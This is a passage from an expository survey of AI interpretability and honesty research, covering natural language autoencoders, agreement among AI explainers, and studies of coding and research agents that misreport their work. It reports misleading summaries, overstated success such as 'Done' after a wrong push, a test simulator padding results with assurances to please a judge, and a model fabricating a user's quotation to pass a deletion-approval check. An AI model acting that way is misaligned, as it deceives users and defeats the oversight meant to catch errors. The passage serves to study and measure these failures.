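| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The parts were of five types, and always guessing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. Written descriptions were harder, and the best model scored only 0.59 out of 1 on them.

The three stronger models rarely proposed a hypothesis that their observations didn't support, but they had more trouble testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. One agent studying a spam detector suggested that one part combined information from earlier words. Its planned test would have shown that the part mattered, but not whether it combined anything, yet a positive result would have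 looked like confirmation of the whole hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. The agent ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it identified the network's task as often as HyVE did with the same model, in 77% of cases. HyVE described individual parts better, but someone who judged the two only by whether they identified the task would see no difference.

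Benchmark scores also did not predict which model would do best on a naturally trained network. In a case study of ten parts that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's, although Gemini had been the best at identifying tasks on the benchmark. Gemini often treated a part whose output correlated with the answer as a cause of the answer, a mistake OpenAI warned about in 2023. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models.

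### Agreement among explainers

Features in large models have no published explanation or known program to check a label against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between models as a substitute. Llama, GPT and Gemini models each label a feature, and software groups similar phrases from the three labels to show where they agree. Human experts see this consensus alongside passages that activate the feature and three automatic scores for each label. The experts sort some features by hand, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest.

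Three experts each used DECODE to sort 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b in about two hours. Keeping people involved helped catch noisy features, which activate on passages with no common pattern, so no label for them can be right. When the researchers sorted features by automatic scores alone, 58% of the noisy ones passed as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of them. But the experts' overall accuracy was only slightly better than that of the automatic method, mainly because the classifier did poorly at extending their judgments to other features. The reference answers also came from one of the researchers working with an AI model, so they aren't independent ground truth.

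The consensus also influenced the experts. One of them read it before looking at the passages, and later changed their ratings of three features from poorly explained to well explained. For one of these features, the consensus explanation was "missing". The expert at first found few passages that fitted, then decided that phrases such as "citation omitted" counted. That decision may well be correct, but Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to anchoring, and recommend that people study the evidence before they see the consensus.

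Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share biases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

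Suppose two explainers each accept 20 out of 100 false labels. If their mistakes are independent, they will both accept about 4. With a correlation of 0.25, they will both accept 8. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will both accept all 20, and the second explainer will catch none of the false labels that the first one accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims. For some pairs of models, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families hardly helped. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their activations, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The researchers also cite a finding that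 a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

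None of these experiments measured agreement about features, where the problem could be worse or better. It might be worse because explainers of the same feature usually work from similar evidence, namely passages that activate it. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000", three explainers might all see passages about the turn of the millennium and write "years around 2000". A fourth would probably make the same mistake, but running the model on a sentence containing "2001" would expose it.

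## Can a model's internal activations be translated into trustworthy English?

Labels for single features describe a network one small piece at a time. A more ambitious approach has a language model read a whole activation and describe it in a few sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known tool for this, and Anthropic has used it to audit new Claude models before releasing them. The tool has helped researchers find real problems, but most of the specific details in its explanations are wrong when checked against the text the model was reading.

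### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is English text. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
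- The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To calculate this, you subtract one list of numbers from the other, square each difference, add up the squares, and average the result over many activations. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

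FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose that always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, and the NLA reduces this to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.50), or 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would give 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Neither formula depends on whether the explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the text doesn't have to be readable either, and in some early runs it became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, they first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at that point. Reinforcement learning then improves the reconstruction, with a penalty if the verbaliser's writing drifts too far from its starting point. The explanations are in fluent English because the verbaliser was first trained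 on Claude's fluent guesses.

### What the explanations helped researchers find

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations like this, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is probably the best evidence for the method, because the hypothesis could easily have been wrong and the data that confirmed it did not depend on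 the NLA.

In another case, the researchers gave the same model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then reused that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the finding that Claude reused its earlier answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since Claude read the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output. But the graph traced only the number, so the conclusion about deception still depends on the NLA.

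The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. They had Claude complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line suggested that Claude planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

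In a similar experiment, a prompt asked Claude for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation had captured one of the model's beliefs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation, that the edit only added the information that even numbers are penalised, and Claude responded as it would to a prompt containing it. This seems right. The experiment shows that the text can steer the model, but not that the explanation captured a belief, because a memory of the instructions or an inclination towards even numbers would respond to the edit in the same way.

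The NLA also helped an auditing agent investigate the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an agent without access to the training data that had instilled the goal found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed. The explanations from NLAs that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the goal behind them. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases it exploited, the NLA didn't help because searching already worked well enough.

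### Themes are more reliable than details

The explanation that revealed the plan to rhyme with "rabbit" also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Mistakes like this are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the explanations' claims against the text, and found that the text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. Zhang and Turner (2026), who later tested NLAs on a smaller model, give the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 4.6 as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

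The results are worse for smaller models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the model, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. In one example, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA that the researchers had trained themselves wrote that his full name was Kristopher Ellis, and then gave two other surnames.

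Yet the same explanations were informative. An AI reader that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Every name in the Hart explanation is wrong, but a reader can still learn from it that the text is about someone's real name.

More training doesn't seem to fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, the rate of false claims went up.

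These checks are limited because they compare an explanation with the text, not with the activation. They can show whether the text mentioned a white jacket, but not whether the model had the wrong idea about its user. When Claude was about to switch to Russian, the claim that the user was Russian had no support in the early part of the prompt. A judge would have marked it as unsupported, but it was the claim that led the researchers to the faulty training data.

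### Training an NLA on false descriptions

The verbaliser starts by imitating Claude's guesses, so Zhang and Turner tested what happens when those guesses are bad. Their experiment, which Lek and colleagues cite, used Qwen2.5-7B. For one NLA, Claude guessed as usual what Qwen would be thinking about. For the other, they told Claude to identify the relevant features and then write related nonsense in which every statement was false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages.

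Both NLAs then went through the usual reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged their claims against the text, using 1,000 samples.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the normal one, although Claude judged 99.3% of its claims to be false. The normal NLA's claims became less truthful as its reconstruction improved.

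Training did remove some irrelevant text. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended each of Claude's descriptions with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser stopped writing it about an eighth of the way through reinforcement learning. A false claim can help the reconstructor if it varies with the input, but this sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping.

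Zhang and Turner propose two reasons why false explanations work so well for reconstruction. First, a few true statements may be enough. Even when told to write nonsense, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last word matters far more for reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained on only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the claims may be false in a consistent way. If texts about textiles tend to produce false claims about crafts, the reconstructor can learn to infer the real topic from them.

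Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the experiment used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used, so the 99.3% figure is probably a poor guide to how often the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is wrong. The Opus NLA is right much more often, but its FVE is only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA. A higher FVE therefore doesn't mean the explanations are more truthful, at least when comparing NLAs for different models.

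### Why reconstruction can't guarantee truth

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found evidence for the first reason by changing one claim at a time in an NLA's explanations and rebuilding the activation. Of the 1,517 specific claims tested, only about 2% noticeably affected the rebuilt activation when changed. The true share is probably higher, because when Dingeto tried the test on a topic known to be present, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. But reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it relied on the gist. Many of the details may not have been in the activation, since a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist.

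Experiments on toy networks, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, support the second reason. In all five runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, with the verbaliser using false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use that wording. It isn't clear how common such codes are in real NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated explanations into French, paraphrased them and shuffled their order, reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But a code could also depend on the explanations' meaning, and such a code would survive translation.

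Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out an explanation that misinforms its reader. Suppose a verbaliser writes "London" whenever it would have written "Paris", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The loss and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) stay the same, but the explanation names the wrong city. Any consistent relabelling has the same effect.

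Denamganaï also measured how much readers can learn from real explanations. For 96 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two facts changed. An AI reader then tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation. The score is the share of false versions that the reader ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half. Because a reader can sometimes guess the true account from its wording, Denamganaï measured a floor by giving the reader the explanation of a different conversation. The normalised gain is calculated as it was for self-explanations, with this floor in place of the accuracy without an explanation.

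For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain was about 25%. A reader with the conversation gained 92% to 100%, so the task was not too hard. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, most methods of reading Qwen's explanations or activations did much better, with gains of 58% to 74%. The explanations contained enough information to identify which conversation an activation came from, but not to distinguish a true account of it from a slightly false one. An auditor usually needs to make that finer distinction, for example to decide whether a model ignored a tool's output or never received it.

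Researchers have proposed two remedies. Lek and colleagues change the reward, because the ordinary loss doesn't reward some true information. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no credit. Their method, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor clean up noisy copies of the activation instead, and knowing that the answer is left or right helps it do that. Compared with NLAs that they trained in the ordinary way, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, so most claims still failed.

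Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a probe can always read certain facts from its activations, then checks the explanation against the probe. On a small model, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without this training. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, whereas NLAs are attractive mainly because they can reveal things nobody thought to look for.

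### Do the explanations reveal anything that the text doesn't?

Even a true explanation may tell a researcher nothing new if it only describes the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two earlier methods for turning activations into text. The verbaliser had to answer questions such as which currency a country uses. It received the activations of a model that had read the country's name, but not the name itself. For comparison, the same language model answered the questions from the text alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the better method and the text-only model both got 64% right. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better, at 68% against 61%.

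These results show that the benchmarks couldn't have detected whether the methods read anything beyond the text, but they don't prove that the methods never do. More worryingly, in a test where the verbaliser had learned facts that the target model hadn't, it tended to use those facts in its answers. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the target model had learned something dangerous. NLAs reduce this mismatch because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could still make its own inferences from an activation and describe something that isn't there. They also say that a model with the full text would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness.

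The best evidence that NLAs can report information that isn't in the text comes from *NLAs read thoughts beyond the J space* (2026), an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. The model read the same neutral text with and without a vector for a concept, such as elephants or secrecy, added to its activations. The NLA named the concept 46% of the time with a weak injection and never without one. Since the text was identical, the information must have come from the activation. However, an injected concept is artificial and much more like a theme than a detail, and the NLA sometimes invented a setting for it, including a Batman franchise.

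The NLA did worse with information that arose naturally. Denamganaï repeated the hint test used on reasoning traces, with models that answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. A probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, so the activation contained that information, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit from giving interpretability tools to an AI agent that had to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with an NLA than with the transcript alone, and switching to agents from other companies didn't help. The explanations usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it. But for edits that changed the behaviour, they contained the causal link only 0.6% of the time. A researcher might read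 "parameter names" and "wrong range" in the same explanation and still have to guess that one caused the other.

The auditing agent, by contrast, benefited from its NLA. One possible reason is that its target had a single hidden goal that researchers had trained into it, while Karvonen's team studied many naturally occurring behaviours. Another is that the auditing agent could question the model to follow up a clue, whereas Karvonen's agent could only read.

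### Using explanations as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, since these are more often true. They then test promising ideas with other methods. This makes sense because a false lead wastes some time, but a true one can save weeks of searching through training data. One advantage of NLAs over activation oracles, a related tool that answers questions about activations, is that NLAs don't need a question. Someone who asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian must first think of that possibility, and the question itself suggests an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles also hallucinate and give vague answers.

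NLAs need a lot of compute, which limits how widely they can be used. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. Researchers therefore have to sample, or have another AI system search and summarise the explanations. Sampling can miss evidence. When researchers tested whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected Claude's suspicion that it was being tested less often than Claude expressed it in writing, apparently because they had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. An auditor who finds no problem in such a sample therefore can't rule one out.

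Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to confirm independently. Anthropic reports that explanations of Claude's activations showed signs that it knew it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to become less common when they made test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the explanations reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, a model could produce the same pattern without believing it was being tested, if it represented the prompt as artificial or recognised the formatting of a benchmark. One explanation that counted as a sign of awareness described a task as consistent with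 the format of SWE-bench, which fits either interpretation.

The researchers could look for the faulty training data in the case of the Russian replies, and trace where the 491 came from in the case of the calculator. They have no comparable record of what Claude believes, but they can still make a test more realistic and see whether Claude behaves differently. The result would be useful to know even if the explanation was wrong.

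## How often do coding agents misreport what they did?

Researchers can check a coding agent's work report against its logs and files, although they have no record of what the model believes. When they checked 435 reports from real programming sessions this way, more than a third contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In most of the false claims they studied in detail, the agent had edited the code, run the tests or pushed the change, but overstated what this had achieved.

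### From invented actions to exaggerated results

Earlier models sometimes claimed to have done work they hadn't done. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no way to run code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run Python, and once said it had done so on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When a user pointed out that a number it had supposedly tested wasn't prime, it blamed a copying mistake.

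Coding agents now have real tools, and their false claims look different. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They started with 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept the cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted or corrected the mistake.

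A chatbot may back down even when it was right, so an admission alone proves little. So two of the researchers checked each claim against the record of the work and sorted the claims by type of error. They excluded 56 claims because they couldn't tell from the record whether those claims were true, which left 339. Some claims had more than one type of error, so the counts below add up to more than 339.

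| Category | What was wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235 claims, 69.3%) | A required part was missing from work reported as complete | 110 |
| | The code failed under a condition it was supposed to handle | 71 |
| | The agent took an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked | 56 |
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| | Wrong account of what the agent did, or when | 13 |
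| | Wrong number | 11 |
| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Unproven cause stated as fact | 25 |
| | Wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Work or results credited to the wrong part of the software | 13 |
| | Work or results credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |

Only 13 claims misreported the agent's own actions, as o3's claim about its imaginary laptop did. Some of the 13 still contained a good deal of truth. One agent said it had added a tooltip, a small explanatory label, in seven places in a program. In one of them, it had imported the tooltip code but never displayed the tooltip.

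Some of the other mistakes were trivial. An agent that had created four new to-do files reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, but the correct total was 10. Other mistakes could lead a developer to stop checking too early. One agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors in code, but filtered the output so that it saw only that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

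### Passing tests don't vouch for the report

In one case, a developer's program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only when challenged. The routine discarded any chunk of SQL (the language of database commands) that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so the routine created no tables.

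In another case, the developer needed changes merged into an existing pull request. The agent merged them and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request was linked to a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to a different branch name, which didn't help, before eventually finding the right repository.

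The 225 passing tests were good evidence about the merged code, but not about whether it had reached the pull request. A developer who checked the test results to decide whether to believe "Done" would have been reassured anyway.

Coding agents repeatedly misreported what they had done. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version. Another agent tested a plugin by itself in a 19-millisecond test with a simulated client, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have described the test accurately and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. The agent would still have received credit for its work, and the user would have known what to check next.

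The same problem affects automated grading. A grader shown passing tests and a confident closing statement may reward the statement along with the work. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments that agents work in. It learned to add assurances of success to its simulated results, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the results more accurate.

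### False explanations of code

Developers also depend on agents to explain how code works and why it fails. These explanations can be wrong even when the agent describes its own actions correctly. In 25 of the 42 faulty technical explanations, the agent gave a cause that the evidence didn't establish.

For example, an agent investigating why an application played no sound delegated part of the work to a second agent, which suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, it was stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", though nothing the agents had observed singled out that component. They later got around the problem by bypassing a whole chain of components, but the fault could have been anywhere in that chain. A working fix like this can make an unproven explanation more convincing, and a developer who believes it may avoid a good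 component in future or leave the real fault in place.

The other 17 explanations gave a false rule. One agent claimed a message was missing because a tool called Fractor doesn't print it during a dry run, a trial that leaves the files unchanged. The user then showed the agent output from a dry run that contained the message, which disproved the rule but didn't explain why the message had been missing.

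The 12.4% figure probably understates how often agents explain code incorrectly. A user soon notices that a server still crashes but may never test an explanation of why it crashed, so fewer false explanations get challenged. Many of the claims that count as overstated success are also descriptions of what code does. One agent reported that a function filtered certain sessions out of a list. This accurately described the lines it had added, and the tests passed, but under one condition the program returned early, before it had collected the information the filter needed, so it filtered nothing.

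Reading the code isn't always enough to catch a misreport. Yang and colleagues cite Ferdowsi and colleagues (2024), who watched a programmer rely on a comment in AI-generated code that described behaviour the code didn't have.

A false explanation can mislead even someone who is looking for cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. An automatic grader marked a few of its solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations seemed so reasonable that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. The grader was right. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

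### How common are false claims in ordinary sessions?

The 339 admitted claims can't show how often agents misreport their work, because they include only problems that a developer noticed and an agent conceded. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues picked 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. Removing reports that were out of scope or too unclear to classify left 435. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another verified the result.

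They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had exactly one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. So a developer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report has good reason to check the rest, since 100 of the 162 contained another.

The paper's accuracy figures for an automatic detector also imply that 484 of 2,356 individual claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful. Most reports were fine. Those with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of the 484, so more than two thirds must come from the 57 worst reports, an average of about six each.

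The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record justified. The agent that reported "All clean" from one line of filtered output would have been unfaithful even if the code had been free of errors. The share of reports with an outright falsehood may therefore be well below 37%. However, the researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful if they couldn't settle it, or just because the agent hadn't run a test.

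The developers in the sample also all chose to publish their session logs and worked on public projects, so they may not resemble programmers inside a large company. Sessions whose results the developer abandoned may have left no log, which would hide some of the worst failures. Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of these reports, not as an estimate for coding agents in general. That caution is right, but even if the general rate were much lower, developers could not safely skip checking what agents report.

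### What a false report costs

After a developer challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user turns and 5.6 minutes. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover only the time the agent spent responding and running commands. They leave out the time the developer spent reading, testing and deciding what to type, so the developer could have lost much more time. But part of the recorded time would have been necessary even if the agent had reported honestly. For instance, the agent was finishing the original job when it pushed its merged changes to the right repository.

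False reports also seem to annoy people. In these conversations, 40% of messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 31% without the first challenge in each case. An AI model first judged the tone, and the researchers reviewed its judgements. They note that the users may have been unhappy about broken software and not about the report.

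All of these effects come from problems that someone caught. If nobody challenges a false claim, a later agent may take it as fact, because agents that resume a long job often start from notes left by earlier sessions. The wrong count of to-do files was already in the project's status file when a user happened to ask how the number had jumped so quickly. The agent then corrected both the count and the file.

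### Agents that admit failure

When a coding agent admits that its work is incomplete, that may be a sign that the rest of its report is accurate. The best evidence comes from *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents had to build or improve other AI agents to a customer's written specification. In one group of tasks, the coding agent had to build a complete system from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It could try its system on two example cases before the researchers tested the system on six others. In a second group, it had to raise a working system's score on an existing benchmark.

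The researchers compared 61 final reports from these two groups with the agent's actions, the finished files and the feedback the agent had received. Nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion conflicted with this record, while none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did. If the nine had been spread at random over all 61 reports, all nine would have been among the 40 only about 1.6% of the time, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

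However, an agent that admits failure also makes fewer claims that a record could contradict. The to-do count shows that an agent can get a fact wrong without overstating its success. An admission of failure is a reason to believe the work is unfinished, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of the report is accurate.

Six of the nine contradicted reports came from the systems built from scratch. In four of those, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had tried. In another, Qwen3.6 reported that a web-research system was complete and validated and that every citation led to a source. In the feedback one round earlier, both example cases had scored 5 points out of 100 and no citations had matched.

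The three remaining reports came from the benchmark tasks. GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file that was identical to the one it had been given. It had made those improvements in a later version, but the customer received an earlier one, which had scored best on the example cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got its own test history wrong. It reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22, and it left out four tasks that had got worse.

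Nine false reports out of 61 is about 15%, less than half the rate in the SWE-chat sample. But Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if the record contradicted it, not if it merely went beyond the evidence or if the system later failed on the six new cases. Counting failures on the new cases would have made the figure far higher. More than half of the reports on systems built from scratch asserted completion, yet those systems scored an average of 11 out of 100 on the new cases. The eleven systems that scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development averaged 9.9 on the new ones. The agents received feedback only on the example cases, so "complete" may sometimes have been an honest summary of what they had seen, but a customer who took it to mean that the system worked would usually have been wrong.

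An AI judge scored the programs by reading the code without running it. Excluding programs by Qwen3.6, which did worst both with the judge and on the new cases, the judge scored the programs that later got zero almost as high as the rest, with averages of 44.2 and 45.8 points respectively.

In another set of tasks, coding agents had to add features to existing AI products. Of the 33 products they delivered, 13 reported outcomes at run time that their own logs or files contradicted. One told its user that it had applied a change exactly once, but it hadn't applied the change at all. Someone who uses a coding agent to build another agent may therefore get false reports from both.

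### What AI companies measure

AI companies can look for false reports during training, where they see far more of their models' work than outside researchers do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes an automatic classifier that flags training episodes where the model's final report contradicts what it did. On tasks shared by all the models compared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of them, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%.

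This looks like progress, but it doesn't mean that 99.8% of the model's reports are faithful. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it would probably miss most of the claims in the SWE-chat study. For example, an agent that reports "Done" after pushing to the wrong branch hasn't plainly contradicted its record, because it did push the code. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them misreports its work.

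In another Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a dishonest summary of its code 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a guide to the Fable 5 system card. The training classifier flagged Sonnet 4.6 in only 0.46% of episodes, a rate about 140 times lower. Both measures suggest that newer models are improving, but the rates are hard to interpret without knowing how each test worked.

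Problems also appear in ordinary use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 real sessions inside the company and found six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Sometimes the reader of a false report is another program. In one session at Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, wanted to delete a job to free up computing power. A safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model satisfied the check by supplying a quotation in which the user asked it to bypass the limit on deletions. The user had sent an approval message but had never written those words. In a case like this, no developer is there to notice the problem, so a false report can pass the check. Anthropic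 found the model working around its safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

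## Do AI research agents report experiments they never ran?

An automated research agent takes a research question, writes code, runs experiments and writes a paper about the results. It also saves the code, logs of each run and the results. The paper is a kind of work report, but it is much longer than a coding agent's closing message, and its readers rarely look at the other files. Auditors who do look find papers that report experiments the agent never ran and, even more often, papers that misdescribe experiments it did run.

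### Comparing a paper with its files

Auditors can check an agent's paper by reading or running the code behind it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems to look for. Reading the code can show that the agent hard-coded a result, left out part of the method, wrote a module that the program never calls, or replaced a named dataset with synthetic data. Running the code can show that it crashes or does much worse than the agent's paper reports.

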